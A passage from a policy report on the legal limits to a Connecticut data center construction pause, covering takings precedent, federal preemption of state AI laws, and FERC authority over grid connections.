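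Based on the court's reasoning, a data center pause would probably be easier to defend than the Tahoe moratorium, because landowners could still build a warehouse or a factory. A developer who had bought specialized equipment and nearly completed the approvals would have a better claim than someone holding vacant land. An open-ended pause would also be riskier than a one-year pause tied to a study, since the ruling relied on the ban being temporary.

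### Federal limits

Federal efforts to override state AI laws seem less likely to block a construction pause than to block the AI safety rules Duff also wants. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. Under the order, the draft law must not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

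An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect on Duff's plan will depend on the wording. A pause based on noise, water and electricity costs would probably be safer than one that halted construction until AI companies accepted new safety rules, because opponents could describe the second as AI regulation.

Federal electricity law is a more immediate limit. States regulate retail sales and local distribution lines, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. In October 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider setting rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission system.

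The rules that ISO New England filed with FERC in November would apply to the hypothetical 60-megawatt project if it connected to the transmission system. If FERC approves them, they will take effect on June 1, 2027, eight days before the Connecticut session ends. If the state then prohibited Eversource from making a connection that federal rules required, the developer could argue that federal law overrides the ban. A freeze on zoning approvals would be less vulnerable to that argument because FERC does not control local zoning.
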